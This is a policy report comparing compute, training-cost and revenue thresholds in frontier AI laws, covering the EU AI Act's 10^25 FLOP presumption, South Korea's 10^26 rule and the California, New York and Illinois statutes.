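# Compute, cost and revenue thresholds in AI law: why the EU and other countries chose compute

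## What the thresholds measure and which laws use them

Several governments have passed laws that require companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to assess dangerous abilities, set out safety plans or report serious incidents. Lawmakers intend these duties for a small group of developers, so each law needs a trigger, which is a test that decides whether the duties apply to a given model or company.

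The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products. It presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", and so falls under stricter duties, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26, ten times as high. California, New York and Illinois also start from 10^26, but they reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Some earlier American bills instead used the amount a developer had spent on training.

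### Counting a training run

A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer feeds the model large amounts of data and keeps adjusting the parameters to improve the output. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of these operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation on numbers stored with a fractional part.

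A FLOP count is a quantity, like miles driven. It is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers state in FLOP per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this mistake when it describes the unit in the American bills as operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. If it runs at that speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, and reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because no data center keeps its hardware at full speed throughout.

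A developer can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For the language models now in use, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes almost exactly 10^25 operations.

The total also depends on which stages of training are counted. Developers first train a model in one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it with further training, called fine-tuning. The EU Act's explanatory text counts both, along with the computation used to generate synthetic training data. Senate Bill (SB) 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward)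 or other material modification. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In the cases they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and at most about 14 percent. They also thought constant re-measurement impractical because developers fine-tune so often. But they acknowledge that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, which is presumably why the European drafters wanted them counted.

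Regulators care about this number because researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as training compute rises, and models with fewer errors have tended to be more capable. More capable models can also be more dangerous. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Compute is also practical to use because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. Heim and Koessler nonetheless call compute a crude proxy for risk. They recommend using it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and using better evidence to choose safety measures.

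### A run, a purchase and a company

A compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, measures the amount of computation used in a training run, regardless of who carried it out or what they paid. A training-cost threshold, such as $100 million, measures how much a developer spent on training compute. A revenue threshold measures a company's annual sales, which may have little to do with AI.

Cost rises with compute, since more operations require more chips and more hours, but the cost per operation falls as chips improve. If a law requires both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, the two thresholds match only at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. If the price falls by half, a run of 10^26 operations costs only $50 million, and a developer can double its size before the law applies. A threshold based only on compute stays fixed as prices fall, so more companies, including small ones,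 can afford a run that reaches it.

Compute, training-cost and revenue thresholds can cover different developers even when the developers train models of the same size. Suppose a startup with no sales trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and pays $150 million for the computing. Two years later, a large software company uses the same number of operations to train a model but pays $75 million because prices have dropped. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations covers both developers. A training-cost threshold of $100 million covers only the startup, and a revenue threshold of $500 million covers only the software company.

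In a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025), American scholars argue that rules for frontier AI, meaning AI at the leading edge of capability, should apply to developers based on what kind of organization they are. They suggest yearly spending on AI research or on compute as a possible trigger. Like a training-cost threshold, this test measures spending, but it covers the whole company and so does not depend on the cost of any single training run.

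### Seven laws and proposals

The table lists the main triggers. It includes two texts that have no legal force, because California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but that still shaped what followed.

| Law or proposal | Compute figure | Money figure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
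| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | 10^26 | None in the test for safety duties | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Final version signed March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Yearly revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with many duties from 2028 |
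| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training compute costing over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |

Every American row in the table has a compute figure, so it is inaccurate to say that Europe regulates by compute and America by money. The first compute threshold of this kind was also American. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it by requiring developers to notify the government about very large training runs. According to CSIS, the order became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own chapter on frontier models at about the same time. Most American state bills still take their compute figure from the order.

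The European law uses compute alone, while the American statutes add a revenue test for some duties. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", whatever their revenue. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $500 million a year is also a "large frontier developer". Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that both groups must publish a transparency report on a new model, but only large frontier developers must write and follow a full safety framework. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only companies above the revenue threshold. Under the statute's definitions, that is a mistake, and it makes the American laws look less similar to the European one than they are.

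New York and Illinois followed California in choosing revenue rather than each deciding on it separately. New York's legislature first passed a different test, then replaced it in amendments that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as aligning the act with California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the Illinois definitions "materially identical" to those of the other two states. Explaining the American pattern therefore mostly means explaining what happened in California, and why the other two states followed.

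By one count, the European threshold of 10^25 covers about six times as many models as the American threshold of 10^26, based on compute alone. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These figures are probably too low, since developers seldom publish their training compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest runs take roughly twenty months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the two thresholds.

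The revenue test currently excludes few developers, because most of those who can afford such runs are very large. That may change soon. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As cheaper chips bring smaller companies over the compute threshold, the revenue threshold will determine how much the law requires of them.

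### Where training cost survives

American proposals that set a monetary threshold once usually based it on training cost. SB 1047 combined training cost with compute, and so did the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, that version required both more than 10^26 operations and compute costs above $100 million. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the final text of the RAISE Act dropped the cost test. The enacted laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no training-cost threshold, and no other American frontier law in force is known to have one.

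Michigan's House Bill 4668, still at an early stage when CSIS reviewed it in mid-2026, sets thresholds for spending on compute rather than the amount of compute used. It would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million on compute for all its models in the previous twelve months. CSIS interprets the $5 million threshold as an attempt to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

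Besides SB 315, Illinois had a second bill with a cost test, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which a senator introduced in February 2026. It defined a frontier model as one above 10^26 operations *or* above $100 million in compute cost. Because a model had to meet only one of these tests, rather than both as in SB 1047, the cost test widened the definition instead of narrowing it. SB 3444 also differed in purpose, as it offered developers protection from liability in return for publishing safety documents.

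Congress has moved toward tests that measure the whole company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft of June 2026, under which a company would have needed $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July. Under its original text, a frontier developer becomes "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, including security and evaluation as well as training. This test is close to the Carnegie proposal, and it differs from a training-cost threshold because a company could meet it without any single expensive training run.

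The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 4 a revised version and two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, were before Congress, and none had passed. Whatever thresholds these bills contain, training cost is so far used as a threshold only in American proposals that a governor vetoed, a legislature replaced or lawmakers have not yet enacted.

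### Three explanations and how to test them

This report needs to explain why the EU and South Korea use only compute thresholds while the American states also use monetary ones, and why the American monetary test changed from the cost of a training run to a company's revenue.

Legal tradition is one possible explanation. European law often regulates products, and product rules depend on what a thing is and whether it is safe to sell, with little regard to its maker's wealth. If American law more readily regulates companies, American drafters would naturally use a revenue threshold. This explanation would be stronger if the AI Act's rules for models followed the pattern of EU product law and American states regularly used revenue tests in other technology statutes. Company-size tests in the EU's other digital laws would weaken it. Executive Order 14110 also weakens it, because it was an American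 measure that used only a compute threshold, although a short-lived presidential order is weak evidence of how legislatures write statutes. The Carnegie paper fits the explanation poorly too, because it argues for regulating the company, which would hardly have been necessary if American practice already took that for granted.

A second explanation is that the choice of threshold depends on who enforces the law. The EU has a specialist supervisor, the AI Office, inside the European Commission, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model below the compute threshold or change the threshold itself. A crude threshold does less harm where officials can correct it. An American state attorney general has no comparable staff and may want a test that is easy to prove, such as revenue in audited accounts. This explanation would gain support if drafters gave workload or ease of proof as their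 reason, and if laws generally used compute alone only where a capable regulator exists. A well-equipped regulator with a revenue or spending test would be a counterexample. The FRONTIER Act would create one if Congress passed the July version, which lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds but keeps both revenue and spending tests.

The remaining explanation is industry structure. Most leading developers are American, and so are many of the startups and investors who fear that rules for the leaders will reach them next. A revenue threshold reassures the smaller companies, and a legislator who mainly wants to cover the largest gives up little by adding one. European lawmakers had fewer frontier developers of their own to exempt. The best test of this explanation is to compare successive versions of the bills to see whether a cost or revenue threshold was added or raised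 after companies objected, and to check whether the companies had asked for that change. If drafters included these thresholds before anyone objected, lobbying can explain at most how high they were set. The explanation would also weaken if European companies pressed just as hard for such a threshold and failed to get one, because industry pressure would then not account for the different result.

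## How the EU's 10^25 presumption works

The EU AI Act defines systemic-risk models by their capabilities and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has those capabilities. The stricter duties then apply unless the model's provider persuades the European Commission, the EU's executive, that they should not. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, even if they are based outside Europe.

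The official text of the classification rules is on the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52* pages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left these two articles unchanged.

### From capabilities to a number

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that have them. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act defines a systemic risk as one tied to these capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

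This definition is relative, so the bar rises whenever a better model appears. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirms that the Commission has no fixed level of capability in mind. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act but do not bind providers or courts. To apply the definition directly, officials would have to compare each new model with the most capable current models, and do much of this before release. However, Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, notes that a model's full range of capabilities may be better understood only once it is on the market.

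The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has to test it first. Recital 111 justifies this by calling training compute one of the relevant approximations for capability, given the state of the art when the Act took effect.

A fixed number can stop matching a relative definition as models improve. Very few models exceeded 10^25 when negotiators chose the figure in 2023. By CSIS's count, about eighteen did in May 2026, so a model just over the threshold may now be well behind the most capable models. Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computation and stay below the threshold. The drafters expected such changes, and the recital describes 10^25 as an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time, by delegated act,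 and supplement with tests of capability.

### What counts toward the total

Under Recital 111, the total includes the computation used in all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. It therefore leaves out the computation a finished model uses to answer users' requests.

The Act counts compute from every stage of development, which can push a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 10^24 to generate synthetic data and 8 × 10^23 for fine-tuning. The total is 1.03 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the Act counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended, the model would fall below it.

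Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. If a developer starts from the parameters of an existing model or merges several models, it must also count the computation used to train the original models.

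Providers may leave out the following:

- computation used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- safety tests and other evaluations that do not improve the model
- research experiments whose only benefit is what the researchers learned from them
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores outputs during training
- the training of a parent model in distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one

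The exclusion for distillation leaves a sizable gap. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^26 operations, then uses 5 × 10^24, including the operations needed to generate the examples, to produce a smaller model that imitates it. The smaller model's compute counts as half the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a training run twenty times as large. The presumption would not apply, so if the smaller model matched the most capable models, the Commission would have to show this itself.

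### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers will usually know in advance because, according to recital 112, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources before they start.

For this reason, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider should notify the Commission then, which may be months before the model exists. If it is below, the provider should keep track of its computation during training and afterward. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so a model that was under the threshold at release can cross it through further training.

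The notice must state the estimated computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider calculated it. Under the guidelines, providers may use any estimation method they believe to be accurate within 30 percent.

### Rebutting the presumption

With its notice, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

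The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission asks providers to support this with results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of capability. If the model is not finished, the provider can submit forecasts, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size and design, its training data and methods, its kinds of input and output, and the tools it will be able to use. Officials will consider how far the model exceeds 10^25. A provider would have a plausible case if its model were slightly above the threshold and had mediocre benchmark results, but not if it were at 5 × 10^25 and had leading results.

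Officials compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so rebutting the presumption at any given level of compute becomes easier as the leading models improve. This lets the Commission correct an aging threshold, but only through a separate decision for each model. There could be many such decisions. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the figure despite appeals from experts and EU governments. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review".

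A provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards. Suppose a company argues that its model could help someone design a pathogen but that filters block such requests. In the Commission's view, the model still poses a systemic risk, which the company must keep assessing and reducing. The filters can help it meet those duties.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, even while the provider contests its classification. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider can still lose the exemption. It must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information proves to have been seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can designate the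 model later. If a provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider.

### The duties that follow

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some basic duties. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes:

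- Evaluate the model with standardized methods and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources.
- Track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on against theft and misuse.

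The risk assessment covers development as well as sale and use, according to the article's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of the large-scale harms involved, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up, or by other means.

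Open-source developers also lose their exemption from the documentation duties if their model is classified as a systemic-risk model. The exemption normally covers providers that release a model freely, with its parameters and enough information for others to use it.

A company's size does not affect whether the four duties apply, but it can affect the maximum fine, which is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The American state laws, by contrast, use revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties.

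The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its training compute is below 10^25 or unknown. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. In either case, it must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

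Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for this decision. The text is available in Prighter's *Annex XIII* and, for the later items, on artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
- (c) the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP or indicated by a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training
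- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each
- (e) results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach
- (g) the number of registered end users

European law treats training cost only as evidence of compute. If a developer has not disclosed its FLOP count, officials can estimate it from the training run's duration, electricity use and reported cost. The annex specifies no amount in euros, and a high training cost has no legal effect by itself.

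Reach has a larger role, because the law presumes that a model meets criterion (f) once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption settles only one of the seven criteria and does not automatically classify the model as having systemic risk. Recital 111 provides for an overall assessment, so the Commission must still decide on the classification. Until it does, having 10,000 business users does not in itself oblige a provider to notify anyone.

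The criteria include the number of users but not the provider's revenue, and the two can differ. A small company with little revenue could give away a model that thousands of businesses adopt. Recital 111 suggests that future thresholds could take into account how many people a model may affect, so the EU could give reach more weight without using revenue.

The annex does not specify how to weigh the criteria, which leaves the European Commission considerable discretion. The Commission states in its answers to questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Designation could therefore remedy the distillation gap, since a small model with unusual abilities could qualify despite its low FLOP count.

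To designate a model below 10^25, the Commission has to find it and justify the decision, whereas a provider above the threshold must report itself and has to disprove the presumption. For a designated model, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

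As of early December 2026, no known official source records the designation of a model below 10^25 or contains a list of systemic-risk models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish such a list and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's announcement that enforcement was starting in August mentions neither a designation nor a list. The Commission may have designated a model without announcing it.

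The Commission does not appear to be prioritising further work on the criteria either. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved the systemic-risk criteria down the list. So the EU's test seems to depend on compute even more in practice than the Act requires.

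### Smaller models and modified models

Articles 51 and 52 apply only to general-purpose AI models. The Act defines these without a numerical threshold, so the European Commission gives one in its guidelines. It will normally consider a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video.

The 10^23 figure comes from another recital, under which models with one billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general. A model of that size reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The Commission preferred compute to a parameter count because compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

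The 10^23 line is weaker than the 10^25 presumption. The Commission calls it an indicative criterion and gives examples of exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A model below 10^23 can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The Commission can also change the line more easily, since it appears only in guidelines. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the consultation draft of April 2025 proposed 10^22. By July the Commission had raised it to 10^23, explaining that the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and nonprofits and did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

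The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Many businesses fine-tune existing models, and treating each of them as the provider of a new model would multiply the number of regulated companies. The Commission therefore considers a company that modifies a model to be a provider only if the change is significant. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 10^25 to meet the criterion.

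A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 if it is not. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have treated the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

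A company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original model's training compute becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model itself. It must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, since the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks. The basic documentation duties for modifiers cover only what they changed.

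The Commission says that few modifications currently meet this criterion and that it is meant mainly for the future. The criterion may miss some important changes because, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge, refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a far larger training run would. Such refinements can use far less than one-third of the original computation. Since the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still treat a company that makes such a change as a provider, but the company would have little warning.

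### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no precise rules for foundation models, the term then in use for large models that others can build on. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, describes the subject as one of the most contentious in the negotiation. The idea of separate rules for the most capable models was almost absent at first and gained support only during 2023, according to *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a note by the think tank ORCG. ORCG proposed a compute threshold as a starting point for defining such models.

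Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, which represents the EU's governments, and led the final talks with the European Parliament and the Commission. In October 2023 it circulated a three-tier plan, summarized in a joint industry statement by Hub France IA and others (2023). All foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable" foundation models, which negotiators would define by computing power, would have additional duties. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems in widespread use and have its own thresholds.

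In a position paper sent during the talks, Google (2023) objected that thresholds based on compute, training data or the number of users were unsuitable. It wanted binding rules only for systems used in high-risk applications, and a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models.

In early November the presidency added proposals on enforcement. According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission would have exclusive power to investigate foundation models, and "high-impact" ones would have to undergo adversarial evaluation. The Parliament's negotiators then suggested their own initial criteria for identifying the most powerful models, the news outlet Euractiv reported. The tiered approach survived opposition from France, Germany and Italy. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that the Commission responded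 with a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall.

The 10^25 figure appears in a compromise document from the final round of talks in December. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing Euractiv, describes an automatic "systemic" category for models above that figure and a new annex of criteria for designating others, including the number of business users. The October plan had a separate tier for scale of use. Under the compromise, officials would consider scale of use when deciding whether to designate a model, and only compute would trigger the category automatically. The parties reached political agreement on December 8. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) credits the Commission and the Spanish presidency with guiding the outcome, which also drew on the Parliament's and the Council's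 positions.

No known public document from the negotiations explains why the parties chose 10^25 over a higher or lower figure. The best clue is which models it covered at the time. One day after the agreement, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker criticized the threshold as too high, noting that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it (Hacker, 2023). The negotiators may have meant to set the threshold just below the leading models of late 2023, which would also match the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered even fewer models, possibly none.

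The Spanish plan to define very capable models by computing power was already circulating before the negotiating session of October 24, 2023, and President Biden signed the American executive order on October 30, so the order does not explain why the EU uses compute. It may have influenced the number, but at most by giving the Europeans a figure to compare with their own.

There is no known record of anyone in these talks proposing a threshold based on training cost or company revenue. The recorded alternatives concerned compute, training data, the number of users and how a system was used. The closest the final text comes to a cost test is the mention of estimated training cost in Annex XIII. The talks were private and many drafts became public only through leaks, so someone may have raised the idea without it appearing in any public record. But on the available evidence, the negotiators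 never had to choose between compute and revenue, so the fact that the Act has no revenue test is weak evidence that Europeans objected to one.

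## South Korea and other countries outside the United States

Outside the United States, South Korea is the only country known to have set its own compute threshold for safety duties on advanced AI. Its AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, passed the National Assembly in December 2024 and took effect on January 22, 2026. An Enforcement Decree sets most of the numbers. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes the Act as modeled on the EU AI Act, with lighter requirements. But its compute threshold follows American practice.

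Much of the Act promotes the Korean AI industry, for example through research funding and data centers. The rest regulates generative AI, "high-impact" AI and "high-performance" AI. Companies must label what generative AI produces. High-impact AI is AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, lending, medical devices and nuclear plants. High-performance AI, which the law identifies mainly by training compute, is the closest equivalent to the EU's systemic-risk models.

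The EU regulates high-risk applications according to how AI is used, but its rules for general-purpose models include a technical threshold, a presumption that applies above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, overlooks this presumption when contrasting Korea's technical thresholds with the EU's focus on use.

### Three conditions for high-performance AI

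Article 32 of the Act imposes safety duties on the operator of any AI system whose cumulative training computation reaches an amount set by presidential decree. Article 24 of the decree sets the amount at 10^26 operations and adds two conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art AI technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by a Korean law firm, likewise treats all three conditions as parts of a single definition.

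A system can therefore exceed 10^26 operations in South Korea and still have no safety duties. Suppose that in 2030 the leading models take 10^28 operations to train, both thresholds are unchanged, and a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations using methods that are ordinary by then. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk, and the company would have to argue otherwise. Korea's definition would not cover the model, because its technology would no longer be state of the art.

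The extra conditions keep the Korean threshold from covering more and more unremarkable models over time, but they make the law harder to apply. A developer can calculate its training compute, but deciding what counts as state of the art, or as a broad and significant risk, takes judgment.

The conditions can only exclude systems from the law. Unlike the European Commission, the ministry cannot single out a smaller system with dangerous abilities, because Article 32 requires a minimum amount of computation. It would have to get the threshold lowered for all systems. An earlier draft may have been more flexible. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, an American law firm's summary of the September 2025 drafts, describes the duties as covering systems above 10^26 or "otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Neither Park nor Shin & Kim reports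 such an alternative in the final decree.

Park points out that the Korean rule applies to AI systems in general, while the EU's covers only general-purpose models. A specialized system, such as one for designing proteins, could therefore qualify in Korea if it met all three conditions.

### Safety duties, fines and the grace period

The operator of a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The operator must also run a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents, and report the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT. According to Park, the ministry assigns these duties to developers, not to companies that only build products on someone else's model.

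The draft rules that Baker Botts summarizes would require operators to submit a first report within three months of confirmation that a system is covered, and further reports every year. Operators would also have to report within a month of a material change or a newly discovered risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. The accompanying guidelines offered three ways to measure cumulative compute: theoretical estimates, statistical estimates, and hardware logs.

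The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, lists three violations that can lead to a fine: failing to tell users that they are dealing with generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, and failing to obey a corrective order. Cooley, another American law firm, adds refusing a government inspection. Neither list includes neglecting the safety duties for high-performance AI, so the ministry could fine an operator for that only if it disobeyed an order to comply.

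Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, argues that the maximum fine of $20,000 would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies, and contrasts it with the EU maximum of €35 million. The EU's fixed amount for general-purpose models is lower, at €15 million, but still hundreds of times the Korean maximum. The ministry's power to suspend a service is probably the stronger sanction, since a large developer could lose far more than $20,000 if shut out of the Korean market.

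The ministry has hardly used these powers so far. It announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it will not impose fines and will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. Officials told reporters in January 2026 that they might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions, and Lee said in July that an extension was still undecided. A developer that ignores the safety duties is therefore unlikely to face any penalty until at least late January 2027.

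### Why the ministry chose 10^26

The ministry first published the figure in September 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, which covered the ministry's briefing, the figure reflects an American national security memorandum and is less strict than the EU's. The memorandum is presumably the one on AI that President Biden issued in October 2024. The figure originated in Executive Order 14110, which had been revoked by September 2025.

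In November the Ministry of Science and ICT opened a formal consultation and gave its reasons again. Its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites advances in AI technology and regulatory trends abroad, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". A note compares the EU's threshold of 10^25 with the 10^26 in California's SB 53.

Park traces the provision partly to California's vetoed SB 1047. The evidence that Korea borrowed an American figure is strong because it comes from both the ministry's own statements and a Korean legal scholar who followed the drafting closely. SB 1047 and SB 53 both pair 10^26 with a monetary threshold, but Korea took only the compute figure. The ministry's published reasons do not explain why it left out the monetary threshold.

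They also do not link 10^26 to any particular dangerous ability. The ministry seems to have looked at the two figures in use abroad and chosen the more lenient. *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act* (Jeon, 2025) reports that the government announced a policy of "minimum regulation" for the whole Act, which this choice would fit. A deputy minister told journalists in January that the government was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus".

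In September 2025 the ministry also said that no model in Korea or abroad yet met the standard, though it expected some to do so soon. Independent estimates suggest that at least two models already on the market did. Park cites Epoch AI's figures of 3.8 × 10^26 operations for GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. He calls such figures speculative, but both are several times the threshold, so the ministry could be right only if both were far too high.

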